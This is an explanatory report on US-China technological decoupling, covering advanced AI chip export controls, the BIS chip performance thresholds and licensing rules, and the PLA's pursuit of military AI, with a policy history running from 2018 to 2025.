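# US-China technological decoupling, advanced chip export controls and military AI competition

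## Chips, computing power and armed forces: the background

Since 2018 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, the machines that make them and related artificial intelligence (AI) technology. One aim is to slow the AI work of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but the PLA continues to request the chips. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen H100s, processors from the American company Nvidia that require a US licence for export to China. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis of PLA purchasing documents, reports that the laboratory wanted to use two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Such modelling is roughly the study of how an object looks to a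 radar or a heat sensor.

Sixteen chips is a tiny order; a large commercial data centre holds tens of thousands. The laboratory only requested the chips and may never have received them. Without them, its researchers might have used weaker Chinese chips, rented time on someone else's, or gone back to older modelling methods. The question about the American restrictions is therefore whether denying chips changes what an army can do and, if so, by how much and for how long.

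### What decoupling covers

From here on, technological decoupling means policies that reduce the technological ties and dependence between two countries and rebuild supply chains in either country without the other. Bateman (2022), in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that in its strongest sense the term means a total technological divorce, which only a few radical voices favoured, and in its weaker sense the marginal loosening of ties already under way. Writers may therefore disagree about whether decoupling is happening because they define it differently, even if they accept the same facts.

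Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, try to measure decoupling by counting how often Chinese patents cite American ones relative to Chinese ones, and the reverse. Their scale runs from complete decoupling, where neither country cites the other's patents, to complete integration, where each cites the other's as often as its own. On this measure the two countries grew steadily closer from 2000 to 2021, although China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009 and then fell. The data end before the major chip controls of October 2022, and patent citations track ideas rather than hardware, so the result does not show how the chip trade has changed since then.

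An export control, one tool of decoupling, is a legal rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places, users or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. Tariffs tax Chinese goods entering the United States but do not restrict exports such as the H100 chip. Investment screening covers money and ownership. A committee under the treasury secretary can block Chinese purchases of American companies, and a 2023 executive order added limits on American investment in Chinese advanced chips and some kinds of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

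Bateman sorts the American restrictions into nine groups:

- export controls
- investment restrictions
- telecoms licences and equipment approvals
- visa restrictions
- import restrictions, including tariffs
- financial sanctions
- rules on technology transactions, such as the attempted bans on Chinese apps
- limits on what federal agencies and their contractors may buy
- criminal investigation and prosecution

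People often call all of these measures "sanctions" or "blacklists", which hides how much they differ. When Bateman wrote, SenseTime (facial recognition) and Hytera (radios) were among the Chinese technology firms that the US government had restricted most, yet none of the measures applied to both. He calls all nine groups "defensive", as opposed to "offensive" policy, which means investment in a country's own research, education and industry. China also has an offensive policy, which predates the chip controls. In 2014 its government set the goal of a world-leading position in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030.

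"De-risking" is a milder term than "decoupling". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, introduced it in March 2023, and American officials soon adopted it. *A Closer Look at De-risking*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says the two differ in scope and end goals. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *China decoupling versus de-risking* (2023), de-risking is supposed to let basic trade and investment continue once governments have dealt with the risks. Chinese officials broadly regard it as decoupling under another name. They have a point about advanced chips, since CSIS itself describes the October 2022 controls as a narrow decoupling in items critical to national security.

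### How an AI chip gets made

No single country could make an H100 today. Nvidia designs it in California and owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out some 80 billion transistors with specialised design software. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA dominate the market for that software. Nvidia then sends the finished design as a set of files to a contract factory, or foundry. For the most advanced processors, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States well behind.

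The foundry builds the chip up in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more of it. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that produce it. ASML also sells older deep-ultraviolet machines, as do Nikon and Canon of Japan. Japanese suppliers lead in the coatings, and American and Japanese firms make most of the etching and deposition equipment. Chinese manufacturers have no extreme ultraviolet machines. They can expose the same layer several times with an older machine, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes them as making serviceable AI chips on older tools by a highly inefficient process.

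A processor also needs fast access to data. High-bandwidth memory provides this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and Micron in the United States makes most of the rest. Packaging joins the memory stacks to the processor on a shared base with thousands of very short connections, and TSMC does much of this work in Taiwan as well. Manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, both Taiwanese with plants in several countries, then mount the packaged chips in servers, typically eight to a machine.

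This spread gives the US government leverage but also means it cannot act alone. American software and equipment are used at almost every step, including in Taiwanese and Korean factories. But the Netherlands and Japan hold parts of the chain that the United States does not, and American officials had to negotiate with both to align controls on chipmaking machines. Chinese firms design capable AI chips, do well in older types of chip and have made progress in high-bandwidth memory, though the Congressional Research Service reports that some experts still consider that memory a key chokepoint. They still depend on foreign suppliers for lithography.

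### Training, inference and why the chips come in thousands

Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called parameters. In training, computers feed the model text in small pieces (tokens), check how well it predicts the next piece, and adjust every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question, summarise a report or label an image.

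The two jobs differ enormously in size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, would therefore need 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but in practice it achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would need around 500 years and the PLA laboratory's sixteen would need about 31 years. A cluster of 16,000 would need eleven or twelve days if the chips shared the work perfectly, and longer in practice because they never do.

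Running the same model takes far fewer chips. At two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model. Sixteen could run several copies or adapt an existing model to a special task. The laboratory's order looks suited to using models that Chinese companies had already trained, and far too small for training one from scratch.

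Connection speed matters because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and expensive processors sit idle when the connections are slow. After the controls of October 2022, Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with chip-to-chip connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, still used H800s for its language model. Memory speed is often the limit for inference, because the processor must read the parameters from memory again for each new token. Nvidia's later chip for China, the H20, had much less arithmetic power than an H100 but kept fast memory, so it suited inference. A rule based only on arithmetic power can therefore miss much of what makes a chip useful.

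### What armed forces want from AI

Modern forces collect more satellite images, radio intercepts and drone video than their staff can look at, and much of the military interest in AI starts with this problem. Software can pick out ships in an image, merge reports from different sensors, and suggest targets or courses of action to a commander. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) gives the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta as examples of such decision support systems. Armed forces also want drones that can navigate and coordinate with less human control, simulations for designing weapons and rehearsing operations, and help with cyber operations. Language models have added some newer uses. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*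 (Department of War, 2025), lists writing code for cyber operations, answering questions for decision-makers and tailoring false content for influence campaigns.

Chinese military writers describe the PLA's modernization in three stages. Mechanization gave it modern machinery, and informatization gave it networks and data. Intelligentization, which the PLA is now pursuing while it finishes the second stage, adds AI. The PLA uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI supports sensing, decisions, targeting and autonomous systems. According to *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University, made this the dominant model of future conflict. But the Department of War judges that the PLA is still working out the theory and operational concepts. The PLA wants decision-support software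 partly because it sees weaknesses in its officer corps and hopes the software will compensate for them.

Much of the technology comes from civilians. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of making civilian technology and firms serve military needs, and vice versa. Xi Jinping, China's leader, made it a national strategy in 2015 and made himself head of the body in charge of it in 2017. In AI, the policy works through fairly ordinary channels such as conferences, research grants, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. China's state defence conglomerates have struggled to develop this kind of technology, so the PLA increasingly turns to commercial companies.

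This makes export controls very hard to write. A licence system that permits civilian sales and forbids military ones needs a line between the two, but a commercial AI company can buy chips for a commercial purpose, train a commercial model and publish it, after which the PLA can use the model like anyone else. Widening the definition of a military user creates another problem, because it can restrict civilian trade. Bateman points out that under a strict reading of a 2020 rule, an American company might need a licence to sell ordinary goods for civilian use to a Chinese firm that does even a little business with the PLA.

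### Chips in weapons and chips in data centres

Missiles, radars and aircraft mostly use older types of chip. Engineers settle a weapon's design years before it enters service, and they prefer chips that withstand heat, vibration and sometimes radiation to faster ones. An H100 can draw 700 watts and needs a server's cooling, which makes it unsuitable for a missile. China makes older chips in large quantities, so cutting off its supply of H100s does not affect missiles already in production.

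Data centres use the advanced chips to train models, run large ones and carry out heavy simulation. A single weapon can still depend on both kinds of chip. Engineers might train a target-recognition model on a cluster of data-centre chips, shrink it, and load it onto a small low-power chip in a drone. Even the training may not be very demanding. Bresnick, who favours strict controls, concedes that several military uses of AI, computer vision in particular, do not necessarily require advanced chips, though he says that fusing many sensor feeds and running language models do. The division between the two kinds of chip may also shift, because the Department of War expects the PLA's future unmanned vehicles to rely on faster and more power-efficient chips.

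### From a rule to a military advantage

The argument for chip controls depends on a chain of causes, each of which is plausible but could fail. Export rules keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers. With fewer chips, Chinese companies train fewer or weaker models. The PLA then has poorer AI for its planning, sensing and weapons, and American forces keep an advantage they would otherwise lose.

Costello (2026), who examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records for the data company WireScreen, found that the export controls had caused friction and shortages but had not stopped the PLA from getting advanced Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also use American chips without bringing them into China. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies, train models on them in data centres abroad.

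Fewer chips may not mean worse models. Engineers can get more from the hardware they have, and they can train one model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation, which gives them some of the benefit of someone else's computing. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, a Reuters report (Baptista, 2026), describes researchers using models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic in this way for defence work. Restrictions can also stimulate the industry they are meant to hold back. Han and colleagues found that US sanctions hurt the targeted Chinese firms and their customers, but that their upstream suppliers became more productive and more inventive.

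A good model may go unused or do little in the field. McFaul and Bresnick read PLA requests for language models that would help control groups of drones and support cyber attacks, but they say such documents cannot show how widely the PLA has adopted military AI. The unmanned systems that Chinese firms advertised in 2024 generally still needed people to pilot them remotely, program fixed targets in advance or supply a lot of other input.

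The last link, from military use to military advantage, is the hardest to test without a war. It depends on what the other side does in the meantime, so Bresnick calls controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time. It also depends on how much AI matters in combat, which is disputed. Bateman argued in 2022 that people may overestimate AI's military importance and that intelligentized warfare was probably still a long way off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, praised Bateman's study in its foreword but wrote that he leaned toward the opposite view on this point.

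## How the US export controls work

The process starts with a licence decision. In a hypothetical case, a cloud company in Shanghai wants to buy 2,000 of Nvidia's H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory. Its order would go through the steps in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Exporters classify their own goods, find out who will use them and decide whether a sale needs a licence, so BIS learns of a sale in advance only when someone applies for a licence. The main deterrent is punishment afterwards, which can be up to twenty years in prison for a wilful violation. The 2018 law lets BIS issue new rules without prior notice or public comment, so exporters may suddenly need a licence for a sale that was previously legal without one.

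### From classification to licence

Every controlled product has a code on a published list. Data-centre AI chips come under code 3A090 if they perform above certain thresholds. Servers containing those chips come under 4A090, so mounting a chip in a server does not exempt it from the rules. The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and exporting an H200 there requires a licence. Macau has a separate entry in the regulations, but all the rules below apply equally to it.

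The exporter then checks the buyer, any middlemen and the final user against the government's lists. It must also ask what the buyer will do with the chips, because some uses require a licence even for products that otherwise wouldn't need one. If the exporter applies for a licence, BIS shares the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under "case-by-case review" they start with no presumption either way. A licence names the parties and goods, and usually sets conditions on what the buyer may do with them.

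### How BIS measures a chip

The current thresholds date from October 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the first set of chip controls. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula counts this as two operations, as manufacturers do, so anyone can calculate the result by multiplying the speed on a chip's data sheet by the number of bits in each number. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts. The speed used must be the one for ordinary "dense" arithmetic, because Nvidia often advertises a speed twice as high that applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero.

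Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (624 × 8 = 4,992). Multiplying by the bit length therefore stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by choosing which format to quote. The H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,832.

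A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and join them up again in a server. A data-centre chip falls into the upper category, 3A090.a, if it meets either of these tests:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 5.92

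A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The A100's TPP is 4% above the main threshold of 4,800, while the H100's is more than three times that threshold.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, and the lower category begins at 2,400 for a chip of its density. If its silicon has the same area as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, its density is about 2.9, also under the 3.2 limit. Nvidia removed 85% of the H100's arithmetic power to stay under these limits.

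Nvidia reduced the H20's performance only on what the export rule measured. The H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, against 3,350 for the H100, and has 96 gigabytes of memory rather than 80. It connects to other chips at 900 gigabytes a second, the same speed as the H100. The first controls, in 2022, had included a test of connection speed, so Nvidia slowed the connections on the A800 and H800 and left their arithmetic speed unchanged. When BIS dropped that test and tightened the arithmetic ones, Nvidia restored the connection speed and cut the H20's arithmetic speed. The H20 could therefore beat an H100 at some inference work while staying outside the controls. BIS closed the gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence.

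The table applies the formula to these chips and to three newer ones, using the manufacturers' published figures.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
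| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

### Listed companies and military users

The Entity List names organisations that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send most of these organisations anything under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that would not otherwise require one, and BIS usually refuses. If the Shanghai company were on the list, the sale would almost certainly not go ahead.

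A listed company can buy through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign firms at least 50% owned by listed companies. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025), this Affiliates Rule took effect immediately and also covered the Military End-User List. About six weeks later, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 through its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). Without such a rule, the restrictions do not automatically apply to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company, but its ownership is a warning sign that the exporter should investigate.

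The military rules rely on both definitions and a list. A "military end user" can be an army, a police force or an intelligence service, but also any person or company whose activities are meant to support military end uses. "Military end use" includes building an item into a weapon and anything that supports or contributes to the development, production, operation or repair of military goods. BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but it is deliberately incomplete, and exporters must also treat unlisted parties as military end users if they know them to be so. A separate, broader rule covers military intelligence.

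### Chips and machines made abroad

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, where US export law would not normally apply. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to goods made abroad with American technology. It applies if a product is the direct result of certain American software or technology, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is the direct result of such software or technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can still need a US licence. The rule has several versions, each with its own list of products and destinations. The version for advanced chips applies worldwide.

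BIS also has to deal with companies that misdescribe the AI chips they order from foundries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre processor unless the foundry can show otherwise. An April 2026 BIS rule describes three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on whether the designer is approved or authorised and on who packages the chip. In November 2026, BIS narrowed those options for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence.

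Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep China from making its own substitutes. BIS lists specific lithography, etching and deposition machines that need a licence. A separate end-use rule covers Chinese plants that make advanced chips, which for processors means roughly the 14- to 16-nanometre generation or newer. A supplier that knows its goods are for production at such a plant needs a licence even for unlisted items, such as a replacement valve. American citizens also need permission to help those plants make advanced chips, which affects the engineers who install and maintain the machines.

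BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed high-bandwidth memory under control in December 2024. It covers memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of area. A Chinese chip designer such as Huawei can therefore get Korean memory for its own processors only from a supplier with a licence. Memory already packaged with a processor is not controlled separately, so before April 2025 Chinese customers could still import it as part of an H20. The same rule extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking machines, but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries that could impose their own controls.

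### Selling H200s to China: the January 2026 rule

Before 15 January 2026, BIS would have reviewed the Shanghai company's order with a presumption of denial. On that date, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips for users in China to case-by-case review. The exporter still needs a licence, and meeting every condition qualifies the application for this review but does not guarantee approval.

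A licence officer would probably first check that the chip meets two requirements, a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits and the B200 exceeds both. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200 as an example, is less than half a percent under the TPP ceiling, so BIS seems to have set that limit to fit an existing product. The bandwidth limit closes the gap that Nvidia had exploited with the H20.

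The officer would then check the route, because the easier policy covers only exports from the United States. A shipment straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. The H200s must first go to the United States, where a US-headquartered laboratory with no stake in the sale checks that they perform as the exporter has described. The laboratory can test a sample of its choosing from each batch instead of every chip. Bringing the chips into the country also exposes them to American tariffs. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the US government raised tariffs at the same time on semiconductors with the same performance thresholds. The law firm Pillsbury links the policy to President Trump's December 2025 announcement that the government would take a 25% fee on these sales.

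The controls also cap volume. The total processing performance of a given chip shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total for the same chip shipped to US customers since its launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. Because the cap grows with each chip's American sales, it does not set a fixed limit on Chinese computing power. But it does discourage special designs like the H20, because a controlled chip made only for China would have no American sales and its cap would be zero.

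The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order. The exporter cannot use foundry capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users. These conditions concern domestic supply more than the PLA, and a finance department could probably document compliance from ordinary sales records.

The conditions on customers are harder to verify. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, for weapons of mass destruction, or for anyone on the Entity List, and that no such party will get remote access. It must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers. It must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026)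 describes this as the chips' recipients screening their own customers. Much of the evidence that the PLA will not use the H200s therefore comes from the Shanghai company that wants to buy them. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but does not specify them.

### Chinese companies in other countries

Suppose the Shanghai company now wants computing power in Malaysia. It could buy chips and put them in its own data centre there or rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owns, and US law treats the two differently.

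Sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China have needed a licence since November 2023, even when the chips are going to another country. The requirement became confusing after BIS moved it into a larger rule in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce the larger rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still applied to firms with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the firms were located. Before the move, the requirement applied only when the exporter knew whom the chips were for. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that it now imposes strict liability, so an exporter can break the rule without knowing that its customer has a Chinese parent.

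The January 2026 rule did not ease these sales, so the Shanghai company can get case-by-case review for H200s at home but faces a presumption of denial for the same chips in Malaysia. Under the guidance, legitimate data-centre operators could, for the time being, keep using and servicing chips they already had.

BIS did not consider renting chips an export. In its view, if the chips stayed in Malaysia and only the results went to Shanghai, no controlled item had left the country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 opinion on grid and cloud computing, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

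BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that freedom without declaring that renting is an export. It attaches a new licence requirement to the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. A later change of use counts too. If the Malaysian operator first serves local banks and then signs up the Shanghai company, it may have to apply for a licence itself, even though the chips have not moved. BIS reviews these applications case by case. (The text of the rule refers to "super intelligence" and "SI" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence" and "AI", following an executive order.)

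"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. About 2,400 A100s or 333 B200s would also reach it. The 70-billion-parameter training run in the previous section would take 758 H100s about eight months at the same 40% efficiency. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which is about five months on 758 chips. A customer below the threshold could therefore still train a respectable model over several months, but would have far too little computing power to train one at the current frontier.

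An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's work across linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. On this description, a customer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, 2,100 in total, without putting any operator over the threshold. The customer could not easily train one large model on them, because the chips would need fast connections and connecting the sites might make them count as linked. It could still run finished models or train several smaller ones. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how sites are added together to be key issues for industry.

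The new requirement depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. An operator that investigated properly but was deceived would have a defence, which a seller of chips to a Chinese subsidiary now lacks.

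BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considers them less of a security threat. But recommender systems and language models can run on the same processors, so the operator needs a way to tell which a customer is running.

A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the intended customer is. BIS sees a high risk of diversion in these countries, meaning the movement of controlled chips to a user or country for which no licence was given. The requirement excludes companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply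 for one. The exclusion does not extend to the rule on remote access, so the American company must still count the computing it rents to Chinese customers.

Data centres that were already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS's main leverage over foreign operators is their need for more chips. The legal position on past rentals is less clear. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", and an operator could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions to challenge them.

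### After the sale

BIS has the most information while it is reviewing an application, when it knows the proposed buyer, the model and quantity of chips, and the laboratory's results. Once the H200s are in Shanghai, it depends on records, company reports, intelligence and occasional inspections, which require the Chinese government's cooperation. The laboratory test establishes only what was in the shipment when it left. Chips do not ordinarily transmit their location, although some people have proposed building location checks into the hardware.

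Even if a chip stays where it is, other people can use it over a network. The cloud company knows the name on an account, the payment method and how much computing the customer uses, but usually not why the customer wants it. Modelling how radar waves bounce off a ship requires much the same arithmetic as modelling how they bounce off a weather front. A customer can also resell access or lend its account to a colleague. Even if the Shanghai company screened its customers honestly, it could still end up serving a defence laboratory that was using a university login.

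Small users are especially hard to find. The PLA laboratory's sixteen H100s would have a combined TPP of about 253,000, or 2% of the November 2026 threshold. Renting that much computing power from a data centre in Malaysia would not trigger the remote-access rule. The bans on military users have no minimum size, but they work only if the operator recognises the customer as military.

Military use is hard to recognize because the chip itself has no military characteristics. A missile guidance unit has a fairly obvious purpose, but the same H200 could run software for a shopping site or a weapons designer. Officials must therefore base the ban on the user or the use. Under the kind of strict reading that Bateman described, a little military business would make a company a military end user, and many large Chinese technology companies have some. If the definition covered only companies that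 are mainly military, most of them could buy freely and supply the PLA from another part of the business. Morgan Lewis reported in early 2026 that industry, Congress and the executive branch were arguing over whether the restrictions were too weak or so strong that they made sales effectively impossible.

The January 2026 rule also sets conditions for buyers that rent out computing power, to try to deal with commercial models that the PLA might later adopt. Unless BIS agrees, these buyers must not transfer the parameters of a model trained on the licensed chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application. They also must not give military users remote access to such a model.

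Read literally, the first condition would bar a cloud company from publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Alibaba rents out computing and publishes open-weight Qwen models, so it would apparently need permission to release one trained on licensed H200s. A developer that buys H200s only for its own use does not have to give that undertaking, so it could publish its model for anyone, including the PLA, without breaking this condition.

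## How US and Chinese policy changed, 2018 to 2026

The United States built its chip controls over eight years, largely by closing gaps in earlier ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would restrict a company or product, buyers and sellers would find what the restriction had missed, and BIS would write another rule. China relied at first on building up its own chip industry. From 2023 it also restricted exports that foreign manufacturers needed, and by 2025 each government was easing its own controls in return for relief from the other's.

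### 2018 to 2021: one company at a time

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, partly because members worried that Chinese firms were acquiring sensitive technology through investments and joint ventures. The law gave export controls, which had rested on emergency powers for years, a permanent legal basis. President Trump's first administration used it mostly against individual companies. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List, citing, among other reasons, alleged violations of American sanctions on Iran.

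TSMC could still manufacture the chips Huawei designed, because its factories were in Taiwan. BIS stopped this in 2020 with a version of the foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. That December, it added SMIC, China's leading foundry, to the Entity List and published the Military End-User List. BIS had previously let Chinese military firms buy goods with both civilian and military uses (dual-use goods) for non-military purposes without a licence.

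These restrictions still allowed substantial trade. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, though companies do not always ship everything they have a licence for. BIS restricted Huawei's access to 5G technology but not to 4G. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list the new owner's company, so Honor could work with American suppliers again.

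Trump had already shown that he would lift a restriction as part of a deal. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a smaller rival of Huawei, because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE nearly collapsed. After Xi raised the case with Trump, the department lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine and new management.

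### 2022 to 2024: controls on the whole country

The Biden administration kept the lists and added controls on China as a whole, which officials could apply without first working out which companies served the PLA. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later BIS restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It said China was using such technology to modernize its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights.

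Nvidia responded to the 2022 controls with modified chips, the A800 and H800. ChangXin Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese memory maker, reportedly recalculated the features of its chips so that they fell outside the controls. In August 2023, while US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. That October, BIS tightened the rules to cover Nvidia's modified chips and sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS's slow rule-making may also have helped Chinese buyers. According to the Congressional Research Service, signs of a coming rule and temporary licences after it took effect gave Chinese firms time to stockpile.

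China's direct retaliation began in 2023. In May its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, the American memory maker, citing security risks. In July the commerce ministry announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would require licences, also on national security grounds. In December 2024 BIS imposed export controls on high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. A day later China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.

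Chinese regulators could also use competition law. They approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Chinese customers could buy a year's supply of Nvidia's processors. Other such conditions require companies to treat Chinese and foreign customers alike, and a company that accepts them may later be unable to obey both governments. China opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024 and announced in September 2025 that the company had violated the 2020 conditions.

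### January to May 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

By the end of Biden's term, American officials worried that Chinese companies were buying or renting chips in other countries. To address this, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the administration's last week, dividing the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could get advanced chips without a licence. China, Russia and North Korea were among those facing a presumption of denial. Most other countries, including India and Switzerland, were in the middle tier and could expect approval for data centres that met American conditions, within limits on total computing power.

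The rule would also have controlled model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. It would have applied only to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about sixteen times the computing used in the 70-billion-parameter example in the first section.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the obligations began, the second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a rescission, but the text stayed in the regulations. This caused confusion over Chinese subsidiaries abroad until BIS issued guidance in May 2026. The decision also ended the planned limits on Chinese use of other companies' data centres, and BIS did not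 replace them for eighteen months.

### 2025: chips, software and rare earths

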